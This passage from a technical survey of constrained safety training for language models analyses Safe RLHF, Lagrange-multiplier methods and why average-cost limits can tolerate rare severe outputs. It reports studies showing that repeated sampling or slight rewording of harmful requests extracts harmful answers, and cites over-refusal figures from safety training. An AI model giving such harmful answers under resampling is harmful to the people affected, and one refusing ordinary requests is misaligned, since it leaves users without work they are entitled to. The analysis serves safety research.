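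This result is harder to explain than it looks. In theory, the best policy under an average constraint is also the best policy for some fixed weight λ, as the next section shows. A λ that changes during training should therefore beat a poorly chosen constant but not the right one.

The right constant may have lain between the seven values. The path of training could also matter, since λ can be high while the policy is unsafe and fall once it has improved, and a real run stops well before the theoretical optimum. A third possible explanation is that the KL penalty was too weak at large ν. The fixed-weight objective, as Dai and colleagues write it, is not divided by 1 + ν, so at ν = 100 the cost term would be much larger than the penalty and the policy could drift far from the reference model. That would explain the poor results at the high end but not at 1 and 2.

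Still, the experiment supports the practical case for a multiplier, because Safe RLHF reached a better result without searching for the right weight. It did require choosing a threshold, a starting λ and a learning rate.

### Rare outputs in training and testing

The evaluation provides almost no information about very rare responses. To plot the costs of the four models, Dai and colleagues generated the answers by greedy search, which takes the most probable token at every step. This gives one fixed answer per prompt, so improbable answers are never sampled.

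Sampling would have helped only a little. If a test finds no harmful response among n independent samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence, or one in 333 for 1,000 responses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* used a much larger test, with four answers to each of about 9,000 prompts. Even if none of those 36,000 answers had failed, the true rate could have been as high as one in 12,000, and somewhat higher in practice because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

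Crowdworkers labelled 2.45% of Beaver-v3's responses harmful, but the labels do not record severity, so these responses could all be rude remarks or could include a few workable instructions for violence.

Training can miss rare catastrophic responses in a similar way. In the third round, the policy generated two responses to each of 5,550 prompts in each of four passes, about 44,000 in all. If each response had a one-in-100,000 chance of being catastrophic, the chance of generating even one would be about 36%. If none appeared, the cost model would have had none to score, and the moving average that drives λ would not have reflected the risk. At the same rate, a service that answered a million prompts a day would produce about ten catastrophic responses daily.

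### How far the method has spread

Researchers took up the data and code quickly. Ji and colleagues, who belong to the Safe RLHF group, report that by mid-2024 people had downloaded the BeaverTails dataset 439,870 times and the Safe RLHF code had more than 1,200 stars on GitHub. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Safe RLHF's formulation the "standard constrained RLHF objective" and uses the group's published cost model to fine-tune a model with only 70 million parameters.

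The constraint has also moved to newer training algorithms. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies a Lagrange multiplier to GRPO, which scores each response relative to others to the same prompt, so it doesn't need the separate network that PPO uses to estimate typical results. Two later projects build on that version. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) tests it on AI agents that make clinical decisions, with one limit on safety and another on the cost of diagnostic tests, and *SafeDojo* (2026) uses it for robots that act on images and spoken or written instructions. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the language model frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during text generation.

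The work closest to the original is its multimodal version, *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for models that take images as well as text. *Safe RLHF-V* states the same rule for every response that Dai and colleagues started from, then goes straight to the Lagrangian objective with J_C without discussing the change from every response to an average.

Their update for λ is different, because they found that plain updates could make the model collapse:

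λ_new = λ + α · (J_C − b), kept between 0 and a maximum ν_max

Here b is the limit on cost. This λ can reach exactly 0, and it rises from there as fast as from any other value. The maximum, called a budget bound, keeps λ from growing without limit. But if λ sits at the maximum and the policy still exceeds the cost limit, the method cannot increase the penalty further, and the constraint has become a fixed penalty.

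In the published training curve, λ quickly reaches its maximum and stays there while the initially unsafe model improves. λ then swings up and down while the cost stays close to the limit, and finally falls to 0. The experiments used three 7-billion-parameter models. According to the abstract, safety improved by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%, as judged by GPT-4o.

Depending on the model and the benchmark, the trained policy beat its starting model on safety in 53% to 85% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. On one benchmark, ordinary PPO trained on safety scores alone won 95.7% of safety comparisons and the constrained policy won 57.9%, but the constrained policy won 77% of comparisons on helpfulness. One would expect this trade-off from a limit.

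Safe RLHF-V also gives better evidence than the original for updating the multiplier λ during training. On one of the three models, it compared fixed and updated λ across a range of starting values. With λ fixed, results depended heavily on the value, and extreme values produced gibberish. With λ updated, the win rates for both helpfulness and safety stayed near 70% for every starting value.

The cost model needed much more data than the reward model. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model ranked pairs correctly 82.2% of the time and the cost model only 54.5%, barely better than chance. With 30,000, the cost model reached 80.4%.

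In 2025 and 2026, no large AI developer appears to have published an account of training a model under an expected-cost constraint. This is weak evidence about their practice, because developers disclose only part of what they do. The safety training they do describe scores responses one at a time, with no limit on the average cost and no multiplier.

OpenAI's severity-based reward for GPT-5 multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A helpful answer with a borderline violation might get 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while a refusal that points to a useful alternative might get 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An answer with a severe violation gets 0, however helpful it is.

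The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team used fixed penalties to train a model with 4 billion parameters. An unsafe response scores −10 or lower, a refusal −5 or lower, and any other response gets its helpfulness score. The refusal penalty mattered because rewarding safety alone raised the refusal rate from 12.9% to 96.6% in the mode without step-by-step reasoning, whereas with the penalties it was 5.3%. One automated judge rated 98.1% of the responses from the model trained with penalties as safe, but another rated only 86.5% as safe.

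Meta's Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (2024) uses the language of constraints. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), it relies on a mixture of rule-based and model-based judges. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) explains that each constraint defines a set of acceptable outputs. The judges therefore decide whether an individual output qualifies and never compute an average cost.

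## What the best model under an average constraint looks like

Safe RLHF's training loop approaches a good policy in small steps, but for any fixed λ the best policy has an exact formula. This policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to the response's reward and cost.

### The formula for a fixed λ

Take a single prompt x and let S(y) = R(x, y) − λ · C(x, y) be the combined score of response y. The best policy maximises the average score minus the KL penalty:

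Σ π(y | x) · S(y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

The sum runs over all possible responses, and KL(π, π₀) is the divergence of the policy from the reference model. The threshold adds only a constant, λ · τ, so it doesn't affect the choice of policy while λ is fixed. Now consider the policy

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( (R(x, y) − λ · C(x, y)) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀ · exp(S/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives S(y) = β · log( π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x). With this in place of S(y), the objective becomes

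β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals 0 only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the best policy. Safe RLHF scales the KL penalty differently, so its best policy for a given λ has the same form with β(1 + λ)/2 in place of β.

In the formula, λ is the exchange rate between helpfulness and harm. A harmful answer gains probability relative to a safer answer to the same prompt if its extra reward is more than λ times its extra cost, and loses probability if it is less. Because the constraint is a single average over all prompts, λ is the same for every prompt. At λ = 0.5, half a point of extra reward offsets one point of extra cost, whether the user asks about shoplifting or nerve agents.

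An exponential is always greater than 0, so a finite λ can make a harmful response very unlikely, but its probability stays above 0 unless it was already 0 under the reference model.

### Two answers to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a safe one (A) and a harmful one (B), and β = 1.

| Answer | Probability in the reference model | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 0 | −5 |
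| B | 0.001 | 6 | 10 |

With λ = 0, the formula multiplies B's probability by e⁶, about 403, and leaves A's unchanged. The weights are 0.403 for B and 0.999 for A, so B's new probability is 0.403/1.402, or about 29%. The average cost is 0.29 × 10 − 0.71 × 5, about −0.7. That is below a threshold of 0, so λ stays at 0 and the policy is the same one ordinary RLHF would produce.

A threshold of −3 does bind. The average cost is 15p − 5, where p is the probability of B, so a cost of −3 requires p = 2/15, or about 13%. The λ that produces this is only about 0.064.

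| λ | Probability of B | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.8% | −0.69 |
| 0.064 | 13.3% | −3.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.0% | −4.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.1% | −4.985 |
| 1 | 1 in 8 million | just above −5 |

B has 6 more points of reward than A and 15 more points of cost, so the break-even λ is 6/15 = 0.4. At any lower λ, training makes the harmful answer more common than it was in the reference model. To reduce B's probability to one in a million, the developer would have to set the threshold at −4.999985, almost exactly the cost of the safe answer.

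A different β would change λ but not these probabilities, as long as the constraint binds. At β = 0.1, a threshold of −3 needs λ of about 0.37 and still gives B a probability of 13%. Because the penalty is weaker, a threshold of 0 now binds too, and it holds B's probability at exactly one third.

### From a threshold to a λ

A developer chooses a threshold, and the formula needs a λ. Strong duality is the result that connects them. For each λ, let g(λ) be the highest value that any policy can reach on the full objective, including the threshold:

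g(λ) = max over π of E[ R − λ · (C − τ) ] − β · KL(π, π₀)

A policy that meets the limit has an average cost of at most τ, so the term with λ never lowers its value. Every g(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best value a policy can reach within the limit. Strong duality holds when the lowest of these bounds equals that best value. In that case, the exponential formula with the λ that has the lowest bound gives the best policy under the constraint.

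In the example with a threshold of −3, the upper bound g is 0.338 at λ = 0, 0.271 at λ = 0.064 and 0.419 at λ = 0.2. The policy that gives B 13% of the time has a reward of 0.8 and a KL penalty of 0.529, which leaves 0.271. This equals the lowest bound, so no policy that meets the constraint can do better.

This result usually requires Slater's condition, which is that some policy has an average cost strictly below the threshold. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), Wachi, Tran and colleagues regard this as easy to satisfy, since a policy that ignores helpfulness can refuse anything risky. But the refusals must also score below the threshold, and they might not when it is as low as the −12 that HC-RLHF tested. In the example, the lowest possible average cost is −5, and only a policy that always answers A achieves it. A threshold of −5 therefore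 fails Slater's condition, and no finite λ gives a policy that meets it.

Any policy whose cost is below the threshold also puts an upper limit on λ. Wachi and colleagues use a known bound, under which the best λ is at most the objective lost by switching to that policy, divided by how far its cost is below the threshold. Always answering A lowers the objective by 0.272 and has a cost 2 points below the threshold of −3, so the best λ is at most 0.136. The actual value is about half that.

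The best λ is also the rate at which the best achievable objective falls as the limit tightens. Tightening the threshold from −3 to −3.1 lowers that objective by about 0.0066, close to 0.1 × λ = 0.1 × 0.064 = 0.0064.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula gives the best policy among all probability distributions. A neural network can represent only some of them, and its objective has no simple shape as a function of the weights, so training can converge to a different policy. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, add that alternating updates to the policy and λ may not converge at all. They illustrate this with a simpler problem in which one variable is updated to raise the product of the two and the other to lower it. Ordinary gradient steps spiral outward from the solution.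 With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step, and 145-fold over 1,000 steps.

The KL penalty makes the real problem better behaved than this, but the standard guarantees still cover only the average of the policies produced during training, and a developer deploys the last one. Li and colleagues propose predicting the next policy and the next λ, then using the predictions to correct each update. They prove that the final policy converges to the optimum if training can reach any distribution, and to somewhere near it for neural networks. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability, as ordinary language models do.

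### Finding λ before training

Since the formula describes the best policy for every λ, it also gives g without any training:

g(λ) = β · E[ log E₀[ exp( (R − λ · C)/β ) ] ] + λ · τ

The inner average, E₀, is over responses from the reference model, and the outer average is over prompts. A developer can sample responses once, score them, and search for the λ that minimizes g.

The search is easy because g is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. The slope of g at any λ is the threshold minus the average cost of the best policy for that λ. This average cost never rises as λ rises, so the search can raise λ when the cost is above the threshold and lower it when the cost is below.

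The formula also makes it possible to train the policy without reinforcement learning. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) for this purpose in 2023. With a single reward and no cost, the formula rearranges to R(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x). Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β · log( π(A | x)/π₀(A | x) ) − β · log( π(B | x)/π₀(B | x) ) )

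Z(x) cancels because both answers belong to the same prompt. The policy's probabilities now predict which answer people prefer, so ordinary training on comparisons can fit the policy without a separate reward model. At β = 0.1, the policy must raise the odds of A over B by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, to predict a 73% preference for A.

One-shot dualization, the method in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, finds λ first and then trains the policy in a single DPO run. The researchers sampled 128 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them with Safe RLHF's published models and used the scores to find λ. They then generated synthetic comparisons by applying the Bradley-Terry model to R − λ · C, and trained the policy on them. In a variant for developers without score models, the developer trains one DPO policy on helpfulness and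 another on safety, then uses their log-probability ratios as scores. The developer must choose β and the safety margin over the reference model in advance, and some policy must be able to exceed that margin.

The guarantee allows for errors in the learned scores. If the safety scores have a typical error of ε on the reference model's responses, the real gain in safety falls short of the margin by at most a multiple of ε. This multiple grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, and is about 3.75 for the policy that gives B 13% of the time. The proof also requires the true best policy to meet the limit according to the learned models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* criticises this requirement as hard to verify.

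In six of eight training runs with λ from 0.1 to 2, the predicted gain in safety fell within the measured 95% interval. In the other two, the policy was slightly safer than predicted. Training therefore came close to the policy in the formula, and each run took about 15 hours on a single GPU. Because the same cost model was used to set λ and to measure the result, the test provides little evidence about actual harm.

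Estimating λ from a sample of responses can give the wrong value. In the experiments, fewer than about 100 responses per prompt tended to make λ too large, particularly for strict margins. In the two-answer example, λ would be too small. A sample of 128 responses would contain no B on 88% of such prompts. Averaged over many such prompts, the estimated share of B at λ = 0 would be about 9%, while the true share is 29%. The estimated average cost would be −3.6, which meets a threshold of −3, so the method would leave λ at 0. The best policy for that λ would have an actual average cost of −0.7, which is above the threshold.

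*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduces LARA, which finds λ in the same way but trains no policy. The reference model generates N complete responses to a prompt, and LARA returns the one with the highest R − λ · C (best-of-N). LARA still needs a reward model, a cost model, values for β and the threshold, an upper limit on λ, and calibration prompts that resemble those in real use.

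LARA's guarantee is that its estimate of λ approaches the right value as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. The bound contains terms that are exponential in the range of the scores divided by β, which makes it too loose to use. Even in the two-answer example, with λ limited to 1, the bound would require more than 10⁵⁰ responses per prompt.

The researchers treat the calibrated λ as exact for best-of-N and as a heuristic for methods that steer the text token by token, since an exact token-level rule would have to average over every possible continuation. But best-of-N is a different policy from the exponential one, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) defines the two separately. In the example, B has the higher combined score whenever λ is below 0.4. For any such λ, best-of-16 would return B whenever it appeared in the sample,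 about 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 samples, it would return B 63% of the time, and the average cost would be 4.5. The λ that makes the exponential policy meet a threshold can therefore put best-of-N's average cost far below or far above that threshold.

The calibration worked well on two models with 3 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, with the average cost of best-of-N crossing the threshold close to the calculated λ. But when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers of one of the smaller models, its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness barely changed as λ rose from 0 to well above the calculated value. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of the two qualities had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scores. Another possibility is that λ changed the cost model's score much more than it changed any harm another judge would notice.

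### Helpfulness first, then harm

Because exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b), training can apply the reward and the cost one after the other. In the example, training on reward alone gives B a probability of 28.8%, or odds of 0.404 to 1. Training that policy further on cost, with λ = 0.064, multiplies the odds by exp(−15 × 0.064), about 0.38. This lowers B's probability to the same 13% as before.

Wachi and colleagues turned this into a method called SACPO. They train a policy on helpfulness with DPO, then use it as the reference model for a second round on safety, with β/λ in place of β. The method needs no reward or cost model. Either round can also use Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. In the safety round, however, it did much worse than DPO.

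SACPO has no step that finds λ, so the developer must supply it. The researchers thought updating λ during training would be too slow and unstable, because measurements of a language model's safety are noisy, so they tried a range of values instead. In another version, they trained a model with a λ they expected to be too large, then averaged its weights with those of the helpfulness-only model. Averaging in different proportions gives a range of compromises between helpfulness and safety without further training.

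Their guarantee covers the exponential policy with estimated scores and a supplied λ, but not the averaged models. It assumes that the true scores are linear functions of known features and that the policy has passed the method's safety evaluation. The bound on how far the real average can miss the limit grows with exp(2e/β), where e combines the errors in the scores and in λ. At β = 0.1, this factor is about 7 when e is 0.1 and about 22,000 when e is 0.5.

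The theory also implies that the order of the two rounds doesn't matter. Most results were similar in either order, but some differed noticeably, which is one sign that the trained networks did not reach the exact optimum.

The method in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* also trains a helpfulness policy first and then a second policy on comparisons of harm. Its derivation differs from SACPO's, but for a fixed λ its loss simplifies to the one in SACPO's second round. The main addition is a rule for updating λ. After each round, people label samples from the current policy as safe or unsafe. The method uses the log-odds formula to convert each response's share of unsafe labels into a cost, then raises or lowers λ according to the average cost.

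The developer needs only an upper bound on the best λ, like the one above. With enough rounds, and enough labels and comparisons that cover the relevant responses, a policy picked at random from all the rounds comes arbitrarily close to the best reward and to meeting the limit on the true average cost. This guarantee assumes that training can find the exact optimum in each round.

The experiments used a simpler procedure. Most runs fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. One version did update λ, starting from the policy trained at λ = 2, but it replaced the human labels with a Safe RLHF cost model and stopped after 20 steps. Its results were extremely sensitive to the threshold:

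| Threshold | Average cost after training | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

Raising the threshold by 0.2 raised the average cost by 8 points, and three of the four policies finished well above their limits. The evaluation used a different cost model from the one that updated λ, so the two scales may not match. Also, 20 steps may have been too few for λ to settle.

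Comparisons with Safe RLHF have given mixed results. Wachi and colleagues found that SACPO beat it on both helpfulness and harmlessness. In the primal-dual experiments, the final Safe RLHF model, Beaver-v3, beat both SACPO and the new method on prompts from the Safe RLHF project's own dataset, while the new method did better on a test of truthfulness. In the LARA experiments, Safe RLHF had the best balance overall.

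The choice of prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Wachi and colleagues measured helpfulness on 129 ordinary requests and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The other two sets of experiments measured both on the same prompts, which came mostly from safety datasets. GPT-4 tends to rate safer answers to such prompts as more helpful, which favours a cautious model.

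## Does an average constraint tolerate rare severe outputs?

For any finite λ, the exponential formula leaves every harmful response some probability. The threshold on the average cost determines how much, and it can leave a lot even to a catastrophic response. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The constraint limits only the average cost, so policies with very different worst responses can meet it equally well.
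2. Safe responses have negative costs, which offset the positive costs of unsafe ones.
3. The cost reflects how sure annotators would be that a response is unsafe, so it need not rise with the damage the response could do.
4. The average covers the prompts that the developer chose for training, and users send others.

Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. A better cost function, for example, would not change which prompts the average covers.

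### Compensation

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. A policy answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The average cost of −2.5 meets a threshold of 0, yet the second answer is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". The first answer may also be more guarded than necessary, so compensation can leave a model too cautious on some prompts and unsafe on others.

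A policy that scored −2.5 on both prompts would give no unsafe answers, but the multiplier's update would be the same because the average is the same. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that the update depends only on the gap between the average and the limit, not on the spread of costs. Chittepu and colleagues replaced the constraint with RAD for the same reason, arguing that an expected-cost limit guarantees nothing about the worst outcomes. They argue that this matters most where harm is rare but serious, as when a chatbot leaks private data.

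### How much harm the threshold allows

Suppose a policy gives a harmful response with cost M a fraction p of the time, and a safe response with cost −m the rest of the time. Its average cost is

p · M − (1 − p) · m

This is at or below the threshold τ when

p ≤ (m + τ) / (m + M)

With m = 12, M = 20 and τ = −3, the right-hand side is 9/32, so up to 28% of responses can be harmful. Setting m = 12 is realistic, since some trained policies have average costs near −12 on Safe RLHF's published cost model. A threshold of 0 would allow 37.5%, −9 would allow 9.4%, and even −11 would allow 3.1%.

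Real costs take many values, but the same limit holds if none is below −m. By Markov's inequality, the share of cases in which a non-negative quantity reaches some level is at most its average divided by that level. C + m is then never negative, so the share of responses with a cost of M or more is at most (τ + m)/(M + m). The policy with only two costs reaches this limit exactly, so no tighter limit follows from the average alone.

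The guarantee also requires a lowest possible score, and Safe RLHF's cost model has none because its last layer can output any number. If safe responses could score −1,000, an average threshold of −3 would allow almost 98% of responses to score 20.

An average-cost constraint tolerates severe responses if they are rare enough. A response with a cost of 20 and a probability of one in a million raises an average cost of −12 by only 0.000032, which is too little for any practical threshold to exclude the response.

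The higher the cost M of a catastrophic response, the less often the constraint allows one. With a threshold of −3, a cost of 1,000 would allow catastrophic responses at most 0.9% of the time, and a cost of one million would allow about nine per million responses. But the learned score need not rise in step with the damage, so a nerve-agent recipe could still score 20.

The bound is the highest rate of severe outputs that the threshold permits, and a trained policy may stay well below it. The training objective still subtracts λ times the cost from each response's reward, which discourages harmful responses that don't increase the reward. Dangerous requests are different because the harmful answer is often the more helpful one. In the two-answer example from the previous section, the costs were −5 and 10 and the threshold was −3. The bound is 2/15, and the best policy gave the harmful answer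 exactly that often.

### If the cost measured damage

One reply is that the problem lies in the cost function, not in the averaging. Suppose a harmless response has a cost of 0 and a harmful one has a cost equal to the damage it does. Safe responses then can't offset harmful ones, and responses that do M units of damage can make up at most a fraction τ/M of the total, where τ is the limit on the average cost. With a limit of 1, a response that does 10⁶ units of damage can occur at most once in a million responses, even if all the others are harmless. One that does 10⁹ units can occur at most once in a billion.

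On this view, an average constraint accounts for severity better than a per-response constraint. A per-response constraint forbids a rude remark as strictly as a nerve-agent recipe, and no ordinary language model can satisfy it. A constraint on average true damage gives the developer a reason to focus on the responses that contribute most to the total, and it allows a trivial harm when preventing it would make the model much less useful.

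Safe RLHF's costs have neither property, and shifting the scale would not help. Adding 12 to every cost would make most costs non-negative, but the matching threshold would move from −3 to 9 and allow exactly the same policies. The constraint has to stop very safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones in the average. Peng and colleagues' own method, RePO, does this by setting the cost of every safe response to 0 while keeping the learned scores for unsafe ones. The classifier in Certifiable Safe RLHF also gives no negative scores, but its maximum score is 1, which limits the cost assigned to even a catastrophic response.

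An average constraint can permit bad outcomes even when costs are never negative. Tetteh and Fleming studied simulated control tasks where the cost counts violations of a safety rule over an episode of up to 1,000 steps, and the average cost per episode must not exceed 25. A policy with no violations in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 violations in each of the other ten would average 10, well under the limit.

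Tetteh and Fleming also measured such a case. On one navigation task, policies they trained with CPO, an expected-cost method, had an average cost of 19, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. That tenth accounted for almost three quarters of the total cost, while the remaining episodes averaged less than 6. The policies also performed poorly, with a return of 2.9 against about 25 for three other methods, all of which exceeded the cost limit. This result comes from simulated control, not language, but it shows that a large gap between the average and the worst cases can arise in training without negative costs.

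Even if a cost had both properties, scale would matter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that language models answer billions of queries a day. If one response in a million were severe, a billion responses would include about a thousand severe ones, each with damage of 10⁶.

The defender can answer that the limit has worked as intended. A limit of 1 per response permits total damage of 10⁹ over a billion responses, and a developer who finds that too much should choose a lower limit. A limit of 0.001 would reduce the thousand cases to one. But harms of size 1, perhaps a rude remark, could then occur in at most one response in a thousand, so the policy would have to be far more cautious about minor harms to meet a limit chosen to make catastrophes rarer.

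The constraint also still lets minor and severe harms trade off against each other. A policy that avoids a million harms of size 1 can cause one more harm of size 10⁶ without raising its expected cost. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether harms really add up this way. Someone who thinks they do needs only a correct cost function and a low enough limit, but someone who thinks no number of rude remarks is as bad as one mass poisoning also needs a separate limit on the worst harms.

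Even for someone who accepts the addition, the average is hard to estimate in practice. If a harm of 10⁶ occurred once in a million responses, the true average would be 1, exactly at the limit. A training run as long as Safe RLHF's third round would usually contain no such response, and its measured average would be 0. If it contained one, the measured average would be about 22. The multiplier would therefore stay too low in most runs and jump far too high in a few.

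### The average depends on the prompts

The constraint averages cost over prompts as well as responses, so low costs on easy prompts can offset high costs on hard ones. Suppose again that a harmful response has a cost of 20, a safe one has a cost of −12 and the threshold is −3. The constraint then allows up to 28% of all responses to be harmful. If the policy answers every harmless prompt safely, all of those harmful responses can be to risky prompts.

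| Share of prompts that are risky | Harmful share allowed on risky prompts | Average cost on risky prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28% | −3 |
| 75% | 38% | 0 |
| 50% | 56% | 6 |
| 40% | 70% | 10.5 |
| 28% | 100% | 20 |

If a developer with 1,000 risky prompts added about 2,560 harmless ones, a policy could answer every risky prompt harmfully and still meet the constraint. The threshold and the overall share of harmful responses it permits would stay the same.

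Removing negative costs would reduce this effect but not eliminate it. If harmless prompts cost 0 and make up nine tenths of the set, a limit of 1 on the overall average allows an average of 10 on the risky tenth. That might be reasonable for a service that receives the same mix of prompts, but the same policy would exceed the limit on a service where more people ask dangerous questions.

Dai and colleagues changed the mix of prompts in every round of Safe RLHF. They divided the prompts into four kinds: those unrelated to safety, safety prompts that the model already handled well, safety prompts that it didn't, and red-team prompts. They added the red-team prompts to restore the balance once the model handled most of the original safety prompts well. In the table's terms, prompts that the model has learned to answer safely act like harmless ones, and new attacks make the same threshold harder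 to meet. The threshold of −3 was therefore a different limit on harm in the third round than in the second.

Peng and colleagues measured the average cost of one model, Alpaca-7B, on three sets of training prompts before training it on them. The average was above 0 on one set, close to 0 on another and below 0 on the third, so whether the model met the constraint depended only on which prompts the average covered.

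### Unsafe responses under a satisfied constraint

Peng and colleagues tested whether safe responses can offset unsafe ones under an average constraint. They started with a set of prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the constraint. Its average cost was below 0, but nearly half of its responses were unsafe, with costs above 0 according to the cost model. Further training with Safe RLHF's expected-cost constraint did not improve the model's safety, and it remained highly likely to give unsafe responses. When they trained the same model with RePO, the number of unsafe responses fell.

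The comparison between Safe RLHF and RePO was repeated across the three prompt sets, with five random seeds for each run and 128 responses in each training batch. In the last steps of training, about a third of each Safe RLHF batch (roughly 43 responses) was still unsafe, compared with only a few responses in each RePO batch.

A plausible explanation is that λ falls once the average cost meets the threshold. Dai and colleagues describe this as an advantage. In their third round, the model was safe enough that training tended to maintain its harmlessness rather than optimise it further. But when half of the responses are unsafe, the fall in λ removes the pressure towards harmlessness too early.

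Peng and colleagues used a threshold of 0, the loosest in Safe RLHF's three rounds, and a stricter one might have left fewer unsafe responses. They also chose the prompt sets to show the effect and measured the outcome with a cost model. Their experiment shows that the average can satisfy the constraint while a large share of responses are unsafe, but not how often this happens in practice.

A second set of results compares finished models. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues used the policy Dai and colleagues released after their first round. For the newer Llama3.2-3B, they ran Safe RLHF themselves. The first two measures use Safe RLHF's cost model on its own test prompts. For the third, GPT-4o scored each answer for safety, and scores above 5 counted as safe.

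| Model | Average cost | Safe share, cost model | Safe share, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B after Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Llama3.2-3B before training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B after Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |

Both trained policies have average costs far below a threshold of 0, yet the cost model classifies 9% of the Alpaca responses and 23% of the Llama responses as unsafe. Both policies also became somewhat less helpful as measured by the reward model, with average reward falling by 0.71 for Alpaca and 1.20 for Llama.

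Because unsafe responses have positive costs, the same figures imply that safe responses average −13.8 or lower in the Alpaca policy and −9.0 or lower in the Llama policy. If costs are read as log-odds, −13.8 means a one-in-a-million chance that an annotator would call the response unsafe, so much of the negative cost that offsets unsafe responses comes from extrapolation.

The averages are low partly because of how the runs were set up. For the Llama run, Peng and colleagues kept λ between 1 and 80, so cost always had at least as much weight as reward, even after the policy had met the constraint. If λ could have fallen toward 0, the run might have ended with a higher average cost and a smaller share of safe outputs.

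GPT-4o's lower figures come mostly from other prompts, taken from four existing safety datasets, so they do not measure disagreement between the two judges on the same answers. They suggest that the cost model judged its own policy on a favourable test set.

All of these responses are common enough that a test of a few hundred prompts would find them, even at a 9% unsafe share. A response with a cost above 0 may also be only mildly offensive. The results are good evidence for compensation but weaker evidence about responses that are both rare and severe.

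### Users who pick the prompt or ask again

A policy's average harm rate doesn't show which prompts are risky. Suppose each of two policies gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, averaged over 100 prompts. The first has a 1% chance of harm on every prompt, while the second is safe on 99 prompts and always harmful on the last. A user who picks a prompt at random faces the same risk from both. A user who wants the harmful answer and knows which prompt to use gets it 1% of the time from the first policy and every time from the second.

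Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give a formula for the chance that at least one of n prompts produces a certain behaviour, when the model answers each once and prompt i has probability pᵢ:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

When every prompt has a tiny probability of causing severe harm, the total risk across n prompts is close to the sum of those probabilities, or n times their average. An average over real usage would therefore help estimate the total risk if it were an average of those probabilities. But Jones and colleagues found that the risk is often concentrated in the prompts with the highest probabilities, and a small training set may contain none of them.

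Asking the same question repeatedly has a similar effect. If a prompt produces a dangerous recipe 1% of the time, a user who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once, and one who asks 300 times has a 95% chance. If the recipe has a cost of 20 and every other response has a cost of −12, the average cost would be about −11.7, well under a threshold of −3. The average is a fair summary for rude remarks, because each one does its own small harm, but a recipe needs to appear only once for the user to have it.

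Rewording a request slightly can matter as much as repeating it. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model answering them. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer it harmfully about once in a million tries. For the rewording "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?", they estimated 19%. A developer who trained and tested on the original wording would see no sign of the problem.

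### Measurements of rare harmful outputs

No published study appears to have measured how often a model trained under an expected-cost constraint gives severely harmful responses. The closest evidence comes from models with other kinds of safety training.

Angell and colleagues sent five such models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without wording meant to get around their safeguards. They compared the most probable answer to each request with 10,000 random samples. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

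| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
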